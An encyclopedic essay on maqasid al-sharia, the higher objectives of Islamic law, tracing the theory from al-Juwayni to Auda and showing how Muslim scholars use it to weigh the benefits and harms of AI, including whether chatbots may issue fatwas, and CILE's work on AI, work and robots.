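# Maqasid al-sharia and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence

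## The five objectives of Islamic law

Maqasid al-sharia is the Arabic term for the higher objectives that Muslim jurists believe Islamic law serves. They usually list five: the preservation of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The list matters most where the Qur'an and the Prophet Muhammad left no direct ruling, and in recent decades Muslim scholars have applied it to finance, medicine and public policy. Since about 2020, some of them, in Qatar, Malaysia, North America and elsewhere, have used it to evaluate artificial intelligence. For example, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective*, a literature review from Indonesia, connects the preservation of intellect with the fight against misinformation, and the preservation of property with fair financial technology.

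That review deals with biased algorithms, lost privacy and unclear accountability, which are harms people already face. Other writers on AI worry about existential risk, which is larger in scale, or epistemic harm, which is less visible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or an epidemic that kills millions is not an existential risk if humanity can recover from it. Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to know, to reason and to judge whom to trust. A forged video does this kind of harm to the people it fools, and also to those who later stop believing genuine recordings. Jurists use "objective" and "preservation" in technical senses, which determine whether a medieval list of five goods covers either risk.

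### Sharia, fiqh and the purpose behind a rule

Sharia, strictly speaking, is the law that God revealed through the Qur'an and the Sunna, the reported words and practice of the Prophet. Fiqh, or jurisprudence, is the fallible human effort to derive rulings from those sources. Its method is the subject of legal theory (usul al-fiqh), which the theologian and jurist al-Ghazali (d. 1111) understood as knowledge of how to extract rules from the sharia's sources (Hammad, 1987, *Ghazali's Juristic Treatment of the Shari'ah Rules in al-Mustasfa*). A qualified jurist who reasons towards a ruling on an unsettled question practises ijtihad. If he does so in response to someone's question, his answer is a fatwa, which does not bind the person who asked. A Muslim can therefore revere the sharia and still reject a particular jurist's ruling on AI, because the ruling belongs to fiqh.

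Al-Ghazali defines a rule as, in Hammad's translation, the sharia's address to people about their acts, such as a command to do something or avoid it. An objective is the good for which God laid down the rule, and usually many other rules. Aasim Padela, in *Maqasid al-Shariah and Biomedicine* (2024), separates the layers using the permission to shorten one's prayers on a journey. Being on a journey triggers the permission, and jurists look for such a trigger (illa) when they extend a ruling to a new case by analogy. The wisdom in the permission is relief from hardship, the benefit to the traveller is easier worship, and the more remote objective is the preservation of religion. Nobody can check whether a practice preserves religion in the way anyone can check whether a person is travelling, so objectives are easier than triggers to extend to new cases and also easier to abuse.

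All this assumes that God legislates for reasons and that human beings can work out many of them. Theologians once disputed this premise, but Padela notes that Islamic legal theories came to build on it. The Zahiris, a literalist school, accepted only purposes stated in the text itself, according to Mohammad Hashim Kamali's *Maqasid al-Shariah Made Simple* (2008). Even people who accept the premise leave some rules unexplained. Ahmad al-Raysuni's *Imam al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law* gives the example of the number of genuflections in each prayer.

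In Islamic law, a maslaha is a benefit that a rule brings about, and a mafsada is a harm. Neither term simply means whatever people like or dislike. Al-Ghazali allowed that maslaha ordinarily means gaining an advantage or removing a harm, but he defined the legal term more narrowly. In the translation on the website of the organisation Maslaha, whatever ensures the protection of the five goods is a maslaha, and whatever goes against that protection is a mafsada. Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), whose theory is the starting point for most later writers, interpreted these terms broadly. According to Kamali, al-Shatibi included benefits in this world and the next, individual and communal benefits, material and spiritual benefits, and the interests of future generations.

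### The five necessities

Jurists call the five goods necessities (daruriyyat). Al-Shatibi, as translated by Yusuf (2016) in *The Shari'ah's Necessary Universals*, considers a good necessary if its loss leads to disorder, corruption and death in this world, and failure in the next. Many valuable things, such as music and foreign travel, do not meet this test, because people can live without them and a society that lacks them does not collapse.

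Religion (din) here means faith in one God and the worship of him. Life (nafs) is human life. Intellect (aql) is the ability to reason, which jurists value partly because a person must have it to be accountable before God (taklif). For lineage, jurists use either nasl, having offspring, or nasab, the line of descent that ties a child to a family. Al-Raysuni insists that only having offspring is a true necessity and that known descent serves it. Property (mal) is material wealth.

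Al-Shatibi held that people must establish and maintain each of these goods and must also protect it from whatever would destroy it. Al-Ghazali had found his evidence mostly in prohibitions and punishments, which serve to protect the goods and which al-Raysuni quotes one by one. Padela and Kamali give examples of establishing and maintaining them.

| Necessity | Classical rule that wards off its destruction | Measures that secure it |
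|---|---|---|
| Religion | Death for the apostate; punishment for an innovator who recruits others | Prayer and other acts of worship |
| Life | Retaliation for murder | Enough food to prevent starvation |
| Intellect | The ban on wine | Education and the pursuit of knowledge |
| Lineage | The ban on adultery and fornication, with a penalty for both | Marriage and family law |
| Property | The ban on taking others' goods, the duty to make losses good, amputation of the thief's hand | Work and trade |

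In the classical argument, retaliation preserves life by deterring killing, even though it adds a second death to the first. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), al-Ghazali's teacher, gave its purpose as the prevention of attacks on innocent people, and Kamali cites the Qur'anic verse on the "life" in just retribution (2:179). The reasoning for the ban on wine is more direct, because wine itself disables the intellect, which the ban protects. Modern authors who apply the objectives to AI start from this case.

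Kamali thinks that early jurists derived the five objectives by asking what each prescribed penalty protected. If so, a good that no such penalty protected had little chance of being included. Even then, the objectives do not match the penalties exactly. Kamali points out that the Qur'an fixes no punishment for drinking wine, although jurists came to class it with the offences that carry one.

The necessities also depend on one another. In Padela's reconstruction of al-Shatibi, nobody would have duties without life, nobody could hold religious beliefs without reason, and life could not continue without wealth. If everyone lost the ability to have children, the survival of humankind would be at risk. Jurists have never agreed on which necessity should yield when two of them conflict.

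### Needs and refinements

Two ranks of interest fall below the necessities. Needs (hajiyyat) are things people can live without, but only with hardship. (English terms vary, and Padela calls this second rank "necessary" and the first "essential".) Kamali's examples include permission for sick people to break the fast, the contract of hire, and divorce where a marriage has become intolerable. Refinements (tahsiniyyat) improve conduct and manners. They include clean clothes for prayer, gentle speech, charity beyond the obligatory tax, and the advice to avoid raw garlic before the Friday congregation.

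The same good can fall under all three ranks. Gamal Eldin Attia, in *Towards Realization of the Higher Intents of Islamic Law*, gives the example of food. Enough food to prevent starvation is a necessity for preserving life, a balanced diet is a need, and table manners are a refinement. Attia concludes that the ranks sort the means by which people reach an objective, whereas al-Shatibi uses them to sort the objectives themselves. Attia also adds a level at each end, one for provision that falls short of the minimum and one for harmful excess, and both call for a legal remedy. Padela applies both models to the food example and gets nearly the same result, so the difference matters less in practice than it might seem.

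The ranks set an order of priority, which al-Amidi (d. 1233) stated for conflicts between legal analogies: necessities come before needs, and needs before refinements. But the rank of a thing can change with its scale. Kamali gives the example of the contract of hire, which is a need for one person but a necessity for society as a whole, because a country could not function for long without it. Circumstances can also change a rank. Kindness to animals is ordinarily a refinement, but Kamali would raise it to a necessity when the animal is dying. He concedes that ranking an interest involves a value judgement about the circumstances, so anyone applying the ranks to a new technology has to make that judgement first.

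### From al-Juwayni to Auda

Scholars were interested in the purposes of particular rules before the theory developed. Al-Hakim al-Tirmidhi, a Sufi who lived around the year 900, wrote a book on ritual prayer and its objectives, possibly the first with the word *maqasid* (objectives) in its title. Al-Juwayni introduced the ranks when, in a discussion of analogy, he divided the grounds of legal rulings into five categories. Al-Raysuni reduces these to the familiar three by merging two kinds of refinement and setting aside the rulings with no discernible purpose. Al-Juwayni also remarked that retaliation preserves life and that other penalties protect chastity and possessions, which anticipates most of the later list.

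Al-Ghazali completed the list in *al-Mustasfa*, his last work on legal theory. In an earlier book he had separated religious from worldly interests and included chastity, but in *al-Mustasfa* he put religion at the head of a single list and replaced chastity with offspring. He added that no religion, and no law meant to reform humanity, could fail to protect these goods, and that all laws forbid unbelief, murder, illicit sex, theft and intoxicants. The first claim holds up better than the second, which is plainly wrong about the world's legal systems today, since many states permit both wine and unbelief. Padela observes that the goods have counterparts in other ethical systems, which he considers one reason policymakers who work across cultures find them useful.

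Al-Amidi stated that there are exactly five necessities. Al-Raysuni sees a long stagnation after him, in which scholars wrote abridgements, commentaries on the abridgements, and then summaries of the commentaries. Al-Shatibi broke with it by asking how anyone could be certain of the objectives, because no verse says explicitly that the law exists for people's benefit and no text lists the five. His answer was induction, in which many passages, none of them decisive alone, can together put a conclusion beyond doubt. He looked for such patterns in the Qur'an and the Sunna, then checked the result against the branches of existing law. He found that rules on worship serve religion, rules on transactions serve property and offspring, and criminal law protects all five. Kamali compares this with knowing a friend's character, which comes from long acquaintance and seldom from one incident. The comparison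 is apt, but it also implies that scholars who know the texts equally well can disagree about the objectives.

The Tunisian jurist Muhammad al-Tahir ibn Ashur (d. 1973) returned to the theory as a means of renewing Islamic law. The front matter of the English edition of his *Treatise on Maqasid al-Shari'ah* (2006) credits him with new objectives in modern terms, including orderliness, freedom, rights, civility and equality. He also reworded old objectives, changing the preservation of lineage to the preservation of the family system, and the protection of true belief to freedom of belief. The second rewording is bold, because al-Ghazali had illustrated the same objective with the execution of apostates.

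Jasser Auda, a Canadian scholar born in Cairo who holds doctorates in Islamic law and systems analysis, is the most prominent living theorist. He treats the law as a system that has to adapt as society changes. In *What are Maqasid* (2025), he counts six necessities, including honour, and likens the ranks to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Younger authors combine his work with that of his Tunisian predecessor, Ibn Ashur. In *Reorienting Maqāṣid al-Sharī'ah* (2026), for example, Utami, Novitasari and colleagues use Ibn Ashur's concept of freedom and Auda's systems approach to analyse human rights and gender.

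### Longer lists, and from protection to development

Honour (ird) was the earliest proposed sixth objective, and scholars still disagree about whether to include it. Kamali writes that al-Qarafi (d. 1285) added it. Al-Raysuni quotes al-Qarafi as reporting that "some have added" honour, and concludes that al-Qarafi did not adopt the addition himself. The quoted wording better supports al-Raysuni's reading. Later jurists did adopt it. Al-Shawkani (d. 1834) defended it on the ground that most sensible people would give up life and wealth before honour, and supporters could also point to the separate penalty for slander. Al-Raysuni replies that honour merely serves the preservation of offspring, that nobody can say where it begins or ends, and that if it counts as a separate objective, then so should food, worship and a livelihood.

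Jurists have long added to the list of objectives, so his worry about where the additions will stop has some basis. According to Kamali, Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) was probably the first to give up a fixed number, and he included the fulfilment of contracts, the rights of neighbours and the love of God. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, a widely read modern jurist, added social welfare, freedom, human dignity and fraternity. Kamali himself proposes adding economic development and research in science and technology, arguing that these now determine the standing of Muslims in the world. If one accepts his proposal, halting AI research sets back one of the objectives, whatever else it protects.

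Attia's list is the longest of these, with twenty-four objectives covering the individual, the family, the Muslim community and humanity. Several, such as justice, security and world peace, concern social order. Honour reappears at the individual level, defined broadly to include human dignity, reputation and the sanctity of private life, so someone who objects to covert surveillance can cite an objective directly instead of arguing from property or family. None of these lists has a separate entry for the natural environment. Attia's comes closest, with the development and population of the earth and human vicegerency, the idea that people hold the earth in trust from God. An author who wants to treat pollution as a breach of the objectives can cite these entries or, more simply, the protection of life, since poisoned water kills people.

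Modern authors have also extended each objective beyond the classical examples. Medieval jurists illustrated the preservation of intellect with the ban on wine, while Attia requires scientific education and the building of academies, and tells people to avoid media that brainwash. The chapter titles of a recent book, *Maqasid al-Shariah: A Civilizational Perspective*, pair the preservation of each good with its refinement. They also pair wealth with livelihood and the family with the order of society, and add the polity as a further good. These newer authors depart less from the classical tradition than they seem to, because al-Shatibi's double duty already obliged people to bring the goods into being, and they mostly emphasize that half of the duty.

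Yusuf defends the traditional list of five, arguing that most of the proposed additions either complete the five or are means of achieving them, so freedom or development can matter a great deal without being on the list. Kamali favours an open list but acknowledges that it needs a more accurate method to keep out personal and partisan bias. He suggests that a standing parliamentary committee with experts in sharia and other disciplines could vet new objectives. Attia sets four conditions for a new objective: no definitive text confirms or rules it out, it conflicts with no objective drawn from scripture, it is at least guided by reliable texts, and it holds across times and places. Padela finds these conditions ambiguous, because if reason alone has identified an objective, scripture cannot then validate it. Padela suspects that Attia left the point vague because he needed the support of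 traditional jurists, who would distrust giving reason full authority of its own.

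## Weighing an AI system's benefits and harms

An AI system often serves one of the five goods jurists aim to protect while damaging another, or both helps and harms the same good. Jurists address such cases through fiqh al-muwazanat, the jurisprudence of weighing benefits and harms that occur together. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organisation in North America.

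The five authors, who include imams and computer scientists, think Muslim scholars dealt with social media too late, after people had formed their habits and guidance could only limit the damage. They want scholars to judge AI earlier. Their paper offers a method and leaves most rulings to later work. They warn nonspecialists against drawing conclusions from the method in isolation.

### From an objective to a design rule

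General objectives (maqasid amma), such as the preservation of intellect, are too broad for an engineer to build from, so AbuTaleb and colleagues derive more specific ones in stages. Scholars and technologists first work together to derive objectives for a single field of activity (maqasid khassa), an approach the paper credits largely to Ibn Ashur. In the digital realm, for example, AI should openly support people's moral reasoning and should not replace it by deception. The last stage is the intent behind a particular rule (maqasid juz'iyya). One such rule would require a system to disclose its limitations, and another would require it to refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. If the rules work, they produce a public benefit (maslaha).

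These stages show why someone might want the rule, but they don't make it necessary. Another jurist could start from the same general objective and decide that, in the digital realm, preserving the intellect means giving people as much reliable knowledge as possible. Under that objective, a chatbot should answer the personal question and cite its sources. The decision depends mostly on how scholars word the middle objective, and they need to justify that wording separately.

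### Three kinds of weighing

Ibn Taymiyya described three kinds of conflict in a chapter that al-Haj translates and comments on in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods* (2025). Two goods may compete, two harms may be unavoidable, or a good may be inseparable from a harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues use the same division.

When money or time is short, people may have to choose between goods. The authors imagine a Muslim school that can afford either personalised AI tutoring or AI tools that help preserve Arabic. They would put obligatory acts before recommended ones and the good of many people before the good of a few. They would also generally put communal duties, which others may leave aside once enough people perform them, before individual ones. This last rule is doubtful, because Ibn Taymiyya puts the individual duty of supporting one's family and parents ahead of jihad when jihad is only a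 communal duty. On his ranking, a programmer whose parents depend on her wages should not give up her job to build a free app that teaches the Qur'an, even if her community needs one. The authors' rule may suit a school or a ministry better than a person.

When every option does harm, the jurist chooses the least harmful one. Ibn Taymiyya gives the example of a woman who flees hostile territory without the male relative who would normally have to travel with her, because staying would be worse. AbuTaleb and colleagues use facial recognition as an example from AI. Police can use it to find missing children and prevent terrorism, but China has used mass surveillance against the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Banning the technology may lead to deaths, while allowing it risks persecution. AbuTaleb and colleagues leave the choice to scholars.

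They place most AI applications in the third kind. Social media algorithms, for example, connect Muslims with distant scholars but also spread misinformation and encourage addiction. The model for such cases is Qur'an 2:219, according to which wine and gambling have some benefit for people, but the sin in them is greater than the benefit.

This method resembles the cost-benefit analysis that governments use, but al-Haj notes several differences. The jurist counts consequences in the next life as well as this one, and ranks religious interests above worldly ones. Al-Haj also quotes the medieval jurist Ibn Daqiq al-Id, who held that people cannot work out the number, size and rank of every benefit and harm by reason alone, and that two things that seem equal are sometimes ranked differently in revelation. So a jurist who weighs an AI system has no common unit, such as money or years of life,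 in which to express the result. This makes the method hard to check, and the result depends heavily on how he ranks the interests. Sabri (2025), in *Weighing Benefits and Harms for Sound Decision-Making*, complains that many scholars rank benefits and harms wrongly, above all in politics, and that few jurists today have the training to do it.

### Prohibitions and the priority of preventing harm

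AbuTaleb and colleagues begin by ruling out any weighing of benefits and harms for acts that the law clearly prohibits. A company therefore cannot defend a forbidden product by citing its profits or popularity. As a general rule, however, this is stricter than Ibn Taymiyya's position. In al-Haj's account of that position, some acts, such as murder and rape, are always forbidden, while others, such as drinking wine or lying, can become permissible or even obligatory when they prevent a greater harm. Al-Ghazali allowed a lie when a permissible goal could not be reached truthfully, and required it when the goal was a duty. So if an AI system does something normally forbidden, such as misleading a violent man about where his wife is staying, a jurist has to determine whether that prohibition allows exceptions before rejecting the system.

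AbuTaleb and colleagues also rely on a legal maxim, a short principle that jurists have drawn from many rulings. It holds that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit (dar' al-mafasid muqaddam ala jalb al-masalih). Its parent maxim, that harm must be eliminated, is one of five that jurists regard as universal, and some scholars think it covers half of fiqh, according to *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims*. AbuTaleb and colleagues take the narrower maxim to mean that a significant risk of harm from AI outweighs a benefit. If a system could improve education but might expose children to harmful content, preventing the exposure comes first.

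The maxim is better read as a rule for cases in which the harm is at least as great as the benefit, or in which nobody can tell which is greater. Taken literally, it would let any harm defeat any benefit, leaving nothing to weigh. Ibn Taymiyya instead compares a good and a harm when they are inseparable, and prefers whichever is stronger. The verse on wine also makes a comparison, giving as its reason that the sin is greater than the benefit.

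Even then, the maxim's effect depends on how the jurist describes the case. If a ban on facial recognition keeps the police from finding a missing child, that failure can count as a lost benefit of the technology or as a harm of the ban. The maxim supports the ban under the first description, but under the second there is harm on both sides, and the jurist has to compare the harms. Medical AI raises the same difficulty, because a missed diagnosis that a machine would have caught harms the patient even if the assessor calls it a lost benefit.

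### Five conditions for a sound assessment

AbuTaleb and colleagues list five things that an assessor must do. They call the list a contemporary systematization, though each item has roots in classical legal theory. They refer readers to a fuller version that co-author Suleiman Hani presented at a 2025 conference of the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America (AMJA). The conference programme, *Contemporary Issues in Political and Human Rights Engagement and Social Activism* (2025), places his paper among talks on Muslims in politics, so the method came to AI from another field. Other summaries are shorter. For example, IslamiCity's *Fiqh of Choice* names the ability to rank priorities as the main prerequisite and adds thorough knowledge of the objectives.

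The first condition is to know the objectives and the legal maxims. A system that diagnoses illness relates to the preservation of life, and one that writes school lessons relates to the preservation of intellect.

Next, the assessor verifies which legal category the new thing belongs to (tahqiq al-manat). A rule applies only where its defining feature is present, so the assessor has to examine the case itself. For AI, the assessor would ask under this approach how independently the system makes decisions, how predictable its outputs are, whether its behaviour changes as it learns, and whether it can produce results its programmer neither intended nor could foresee. The answers determine whether a jurist can treat the system as a mere tool.

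The third condition is knowledge of the facts (fiqh al-waqi), which includes how the technology works and what it does to people. The paper uses the arrival of radio in Arabia to show how ignorance can mislead. Some influential scholars suspected sorcery because they heard voices without bodies. King Abdulaziz ibn Saud had reciters in Mecca read the Qur'an over the radio to scholars more than 500 miles away in Riyadh, which helped persuade them that people could use it for good.

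Considering consequences (i'tibar al-maalat) comes fourth. Al-Shatibi held that, under the law, an act's consequences matter as well as the act itself. An AI tutor may raise a pupil's marks this year but, over ten years, weaken her ability to think for herself or put human teachers out of work. Under this heading the paper includes sadd al-dharai, which blocks an otherwise permitted act because it leads to harm.

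The last condition is to rank priorities (fiqh al-awlawiyyat). The authors give more weight to effects on whole communities than to effects on individuals, to threats to life than to convenience, and to definite harms than to speculative benefits. They also ask whether an alternative without AI exists, since that makes adopting AI less urgent. The ranking does not cover cases where the benefit is definite and the harm is speculative, as in many disputes about AI, including the one on which the authors test their method.

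### The case of AI fatwas

AbuTaleb and colleagues ask whether a chatbot should issue fatwas with no scholar involved. For example, a Muslim might describe her situation to the chatbot and ask what Islamic law requires of her.

Weighing an AI system begins with identifying its benefits. The world's roughly 1.9 billion Muslims far outnumber their scholars, and the shortage is worst where Muslims are a minority, so a chatbot could help people who have no scholar to ask. It can also adapt its answer to the questioner's school of law, country and level of knowledge, which a printed collection of fatwas cannot do. It can search legal texts faster than any researcher. On questions that scholars have settled, it could give everyone the same answer.

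Against this they set four harms:

- **Misapplied law.** Newer models seldom invent citations, the authors think, but they still misread the context of a case and apply precedents that do not fit. Such errors are harder to spot than invented sources.
- **No spiritual insight.** A mufti, the jurist who issues a fatwa, may see that a questioner needs a gentler answer or a stricter one. The authors hold that a machine cannot judge someone's sincerity or spiritual state.
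- **Bias.** Developers train the underlying models mostly on English and Western material. Even a purpose-built Islamic system may gradually recast the law in secular terms.
- **Loss of scholarly authority.** A scholar studies for years under teachers who then license him to teach. Anyone can obtain an official-sounding answer from a chatbot without any of this.

Under the first of the five conditions, the authors rank wider access to religious information as a refinement, because a delayed fatwa is inconvenient but rarely endangers a community's faith. Sound guidance is part of preserving religion, which is a necessity, and false guidance directly harms religion. Necessities come before refinements, so keeping guidance sound takes priority over making it more widely available.

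The second condition depends on the difference between issuing a ruling (ifta) and passing on an established one (naql), which even a child can do by reading from a book. Ijtihad requires qualified human judgement, which the authors say machines lack, so an AI system can at most pass on established rulings. On the facts, they note that companies can change a model overnight without telling its users, and that even its makers cannot fully explain a particular answer. The consequences they fear are that people will stop consulting living scholars and that religious understanding will drift towards whatever views dominate the internet. When they rank priorities, they find a safer alternative, which is to use AI to help scholars instead of replacing them.

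Their verdict prohibits AI from issuing fatwas independently, doing new legal reasoning, or applying general rules to someone's personal circumstances. It allows AI to retrieve settled knowledge and help qualified scholars with research, provided that the scholars do the analysis. AI may also teach basic principles if prominent notices explain that the material is educational, the system refers personal questions to scholars, and scholars regularly review the content. Muslim organisations that use AI for religious purposes should appoint scholars and technical experts to oversee it, and should name the scholars responsible. The verdict rules out much of the benefit of personalised answers, which the authors counted among the main benefits of AI.

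### If access were a need

Ranking access as a refinement is reasonable when the alternative is a short delay, as it is for someone who can see a mufti next week. But AbuTaleb and colleagues also write that, for many Muslims in minority regions, the practical alternative to AI is "a complete absence of guidance". A person who cannot find out whether her medicine breaks the fast faces real hardship, so for her access is at least a need. A recent convert with nobody to teach him how to pray lacks something even more basic. Attia places food under all three ranks, and guidance can be divided the same way. Basic instruction in worship would be a necessity, answers to ordinary practical questions a need, and an instant answer tailored to one's school a refinement.

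Raising access to the rank of a need does not by itself overturn the verdict, since necessities also come before needs. But the authors measure the two sides on different scales, judging access by the harm a delay causes and error by the harm it could do to the religion as a whole. Kamali's example of the contract of hire, which is a need for one person and a necessity for society, suggests that the number of people affected can raise the rank of access as well. If millions of Muslims have no guidance, access is arguably a necessity for the community. The preservation of religion would then support both sides, and the ranks could not decide between them. A jurist would have to estimate how many people would gain guidance they otherwise lack, how many would receive wrong rulings, and how badly those rulings would mislead them.

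Complete absence of guidance may be rarer than the authors suggest, because they themselves mention fatwa banks, collections of rulings that anyone can search online. A distant scholar could also approve answers drafted by an AI system, which would relieve much of the shortage without breaking the authors' rules. People without a scholar would find AI guidance most useful, but its errors could also hurt them most, because they have nobody to catch a mistake. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of religious knowledge, mentions such people as a reason to worry about misinformation.

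The dispute hardly matters for settled questions, because the authors already let AI transmit the answers. Their ban on using AI for personal questions is convincing where a scholar is within reach. Where no scholar is available, a jurist could use the Qur'anic verses that excuse a person who acts under compulsion "without rebellion or overstepping" to defend a narrow exception, which would end once a scholar became available.

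### If AI erred less often than scholars

Published tests do not yet show that AI gives reliable rulings. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts of seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. The best model answered 67.65% correctly and produced fabricated or unsupported material in 21.25% of cases. The models did worst on tasks that require exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract, and better on some that require broader reasoning. Six of the nine accepted false assumptions in a question more than 40% of the time. This matters for fatwas because a worried person is quite likely to build a false assumption into her question.

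Specialised systems make that error less often. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that searches the Qur'an, collections of the Prophet's sayings and an encyclopedia of fiqh before it answers. The assistant has handled more than 140,000 conversations since 2023. When Elmahjub's team tested it on the same questions, it challenged false assumptions 96.1% of the time but answered only 64.5% of the questions correctly and 23.9% partly correctly. It scored 87.2% on multiple-choice questions about fiqh, and 80% and 78% on two exams from an Islamic institute in Chicago. Developers have since released newer models, so current systems may do better.

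These scores don't show whether AI errs more often than the scholars people can actually reach. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same personal questions, without telling the graders which answers came from whom. They would also have to count how often each declined to answer, because a careful scholar admits ignorance. The comparison should give credit for declining when the alternative is a confident mistake. Ansari declined 0.4% of the legal questions. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) found that the most accurate of the older models it tested was not the best at recognising when not to answer.

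If AI did better in such a comparison, the first of the four harms would shrink, and better training might reduce the bias. But the loss of contact with living scholars could grow, because people would have more reason to trust the machine. A system's mistake would also reach everyone who used it, not just the people who consult one local scholar. Kadous and his co-authors report that even Ansari, which is instructed to present the schools fairly, leans towards the Shafi'i school on one measure.

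AbuTaleb and colleagues have a stronger reply, which does not depend on accuracy. They say that ijtihad presupposes "accountable authorship". A scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached his ruling, and answers for it before God and the community. A model does none of these things, so its output would not be a fatwa even if it were always right. But on this argument, the classification of the output decides the case, and weighing access against error becomes secondary.

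The classification shows that the chatbot's answer is not a fatwa, but it does not show that a Muslim would be wrong to follow it when it is probably correct and she has no better source. Transmission and judgement are also hard to separate in conversation. Kadous and colleagues found that people ask for rulings on practice about as often as they ask in order to understand Islam, and one question in their sample was about anaesthesia while fasting. A system that repeats an encyclopedia's answer to that question is transmitting, but if the user adds that she has diabetes and an operation on Tuesday, any useful answer has to apply the law to her case, which takes judgement.

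A council of scholars might try to answer for an AI system's fatwas as a human author would. It could test the system, publish its error rate, correct its mistakes and accept liability for the harm it causes. This is close to what the Yaqeen paper proposes, since it already holds the people who build and deploy AI liable and calls for named scholars to oversee it. A possible objection is that the council still cannot explain how the system reached a particular answer. Whether AI may give fatwas would then depend on whether ijtihad requires such an explanation for every ruling, or only someone who answers for the system as a whole.

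## Work on AI at Qatar's Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics

Scholars at the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) in Doha, who have worked on AI since at least 2021, also study who is responsible for an AI system. CILE opened in January 2012 and is part of the College of Islamic Studies at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU). AI is not among the twelve fields of applied ethics it lists, which include food, gender, bioethics and politics. In a lecture reported by CILE, Tariq Ramadan, an early director, called on Muslims to revive ijtihad.

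CILE's mission statement names maqasid al-sharia, alongside the Qur'an and the Sunna, as a guide to reform. HBKU describes the centre's approach as taking them "from theory to practice in all spheres of life". In their publications on AI, however, the centre's scholars hardly mention the five necessities and argue mainly from human accountability, trust, virtue and the value of work.

They began by learning about the technology. According to CILE's *05/2021 International Seminar "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021), a seminar in May 2021 aimed to teach scholars of Islamic ethics how AI works and what moral dilemmas its practitioners face. Other speakers were to review the ethical principles of Google, IBM and Microsoft, of the European Union, and of governments including Qatar's. AbuTaleb and colleagues later argued that any sound assessment requires such factual knowledge.

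Mohammed Ghaly, a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics, heads CILE and has written most of its work on AI. In *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, a talk he recorded in April 2023, he identified three challenges. People are starting to put machines in religious roles, such as the mufti or the imam who leads the prayer. When engineers ask whether they may build humanoid robots, Muslims have to reconsider the soul, which God breathes into living beings. Gulf governments want AI principles that hold across cultures and still respect the region's religion. Ghaly returned to all three challenges that November in an article about work.

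### Why work is good

Ghaly (2023), in *What Makes Work "Good" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, finds no insurmountable barrier in the Islamic tradition to using AI at work. He reaches this conclusion by reconstructing the "moral world" of work, in which work is good in itself, a Muslim's profession must be lawful, and the parties to a job have duties to one another. He thinks governments have neglected this tradition. Dubai's 2019 AI guidelines hardly draw on it, Qatar's national strategy of the same year mentions Islamic philosophy only in passing, and the 2022 Saudi principles include a commitment to respect cultural values but do not explain what difference those values would make.

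Muslim theologians believe that God guarantees every creature its provision, and most add that people have to go out and earn it, as birds and ants do. Jurists oblige anyone who can work to support himself and his dependants. The philosopher Miskawayh (d. 1030) thought a waking mind is always busy with something, useful or useless, and Ibn Sina (d. 1037) wanted rulers to leave nobody in the city without an occupation. Some Sufis disagreed, thinking that earning a living showed too little trust in God. Al-Muhasibi (d. 857), himself a Sufi, replied that trust belongs to the heart, so a person can trust God and still work with his hands. Ghaly concludes that the dissenters never prevailed, even among Sufis.

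Ghaly concludes from this that a society should not encourage people to be idle, even if machines make them richer, because they also need work to please God, give their lives meaning and secure salvation. Testing automation against the five necessities might not lead to the same conclusion. The classical examples include work as a means of securing property, but a state could secure property without work by paying every citizen generously from the machines' profits. A jurist who wanted to condemn that arrangement would have to place work under another objective, most plausibly religion. Ghaly does not need this step because he treats work as good regardless of what it earns.

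Ghaly finds AI that helps people do their jobs easier to justify than AI that replaces them. If software takes over a doctor's monotonous tasks, she has more time for difficult cases and for talking to patients, which serves ihsan, the virtue of doing things excellently. Ghaly expects receptionists, shop assistants, proofreaders and couriers to lose their jobs first, and he doubts that they will get the new jobs in data mining or robotics. Because Islamic morality gives more protection to people with less power, he thinks society owes them money while they are out of work, and meaningful work in the long run.

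Ghaly nevertheless regards these harms as circumstantial, so they do not make AI at work wrong in itself. He cites the precedent of the scribes of eighteenth-century Istanbul, who numbered between 20,000 and 90,000. When printing threatened their trade, they marched to the graveyard with a coffin holding a manuscript and writing tools. Some scholars issued fatwas against printing religious books, but Muslim scholars eventually called printing a blessed practice. This precedent does not fully support his view, because printing threatened one craft, whereas the worst forecasts for AI concern many kinds of work at once. Ghaly declines to choose between the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, but if the pessimists are right, the idleness he condemns would be hard to avoid.

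### Statues, automata and the soul

Islamic law also forbids certain trades, such as making idols, and some muftis have compared robotics to these trades. In fatwas published between 2002 and 2013, the website Islamweb told engineers not to build robots in the shape of people or animals, unless the robot lacked a part essential to life, such as a head. Jurists had justified the underlying ban on statues mainly on the grounds that people might worship them and that the sculptor seems to imitate God's creation of living beings.

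Ghaly objects that the fatwas contain no discussion of whether these reasons still apply and omit the jurists who disagreed. Al-Istakhri (d. 940) held that the ban suited a time when people had only recently given up idols. The reformist Rashid Rida (d. 1935) argued that its main purpose was to block a route to idolatry, so it lapses where statues no longer lead to idolatry. This applies the logic of sadd al-dharai in reverse, since a jurist who forbids an act only because of its results has no reason to forbid it once the results stop. In such passages Ghaly reasons from purposes, as theorists of the objectives do, but he considers only the purpose of a single rule and never appeals to the preservation of religion as a whole.

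Ghaly also draws a comparison with automata, which is better than the one with statues. Engineers in the medieval Islamic world built these self-moving machines, and al-Jazari (d. 1206) gave some of his the shape of people and animals. The jurist al-Qarafi accepted the ban on statues and yet built automata himself. One of them, shaped like an animal, could walk, turn and whistle, but he never managed to make any of them speak. Ghaly knows of no controversy among jurists over such machines, but says a firm conclusion would require a thorough search of the old legal literature.

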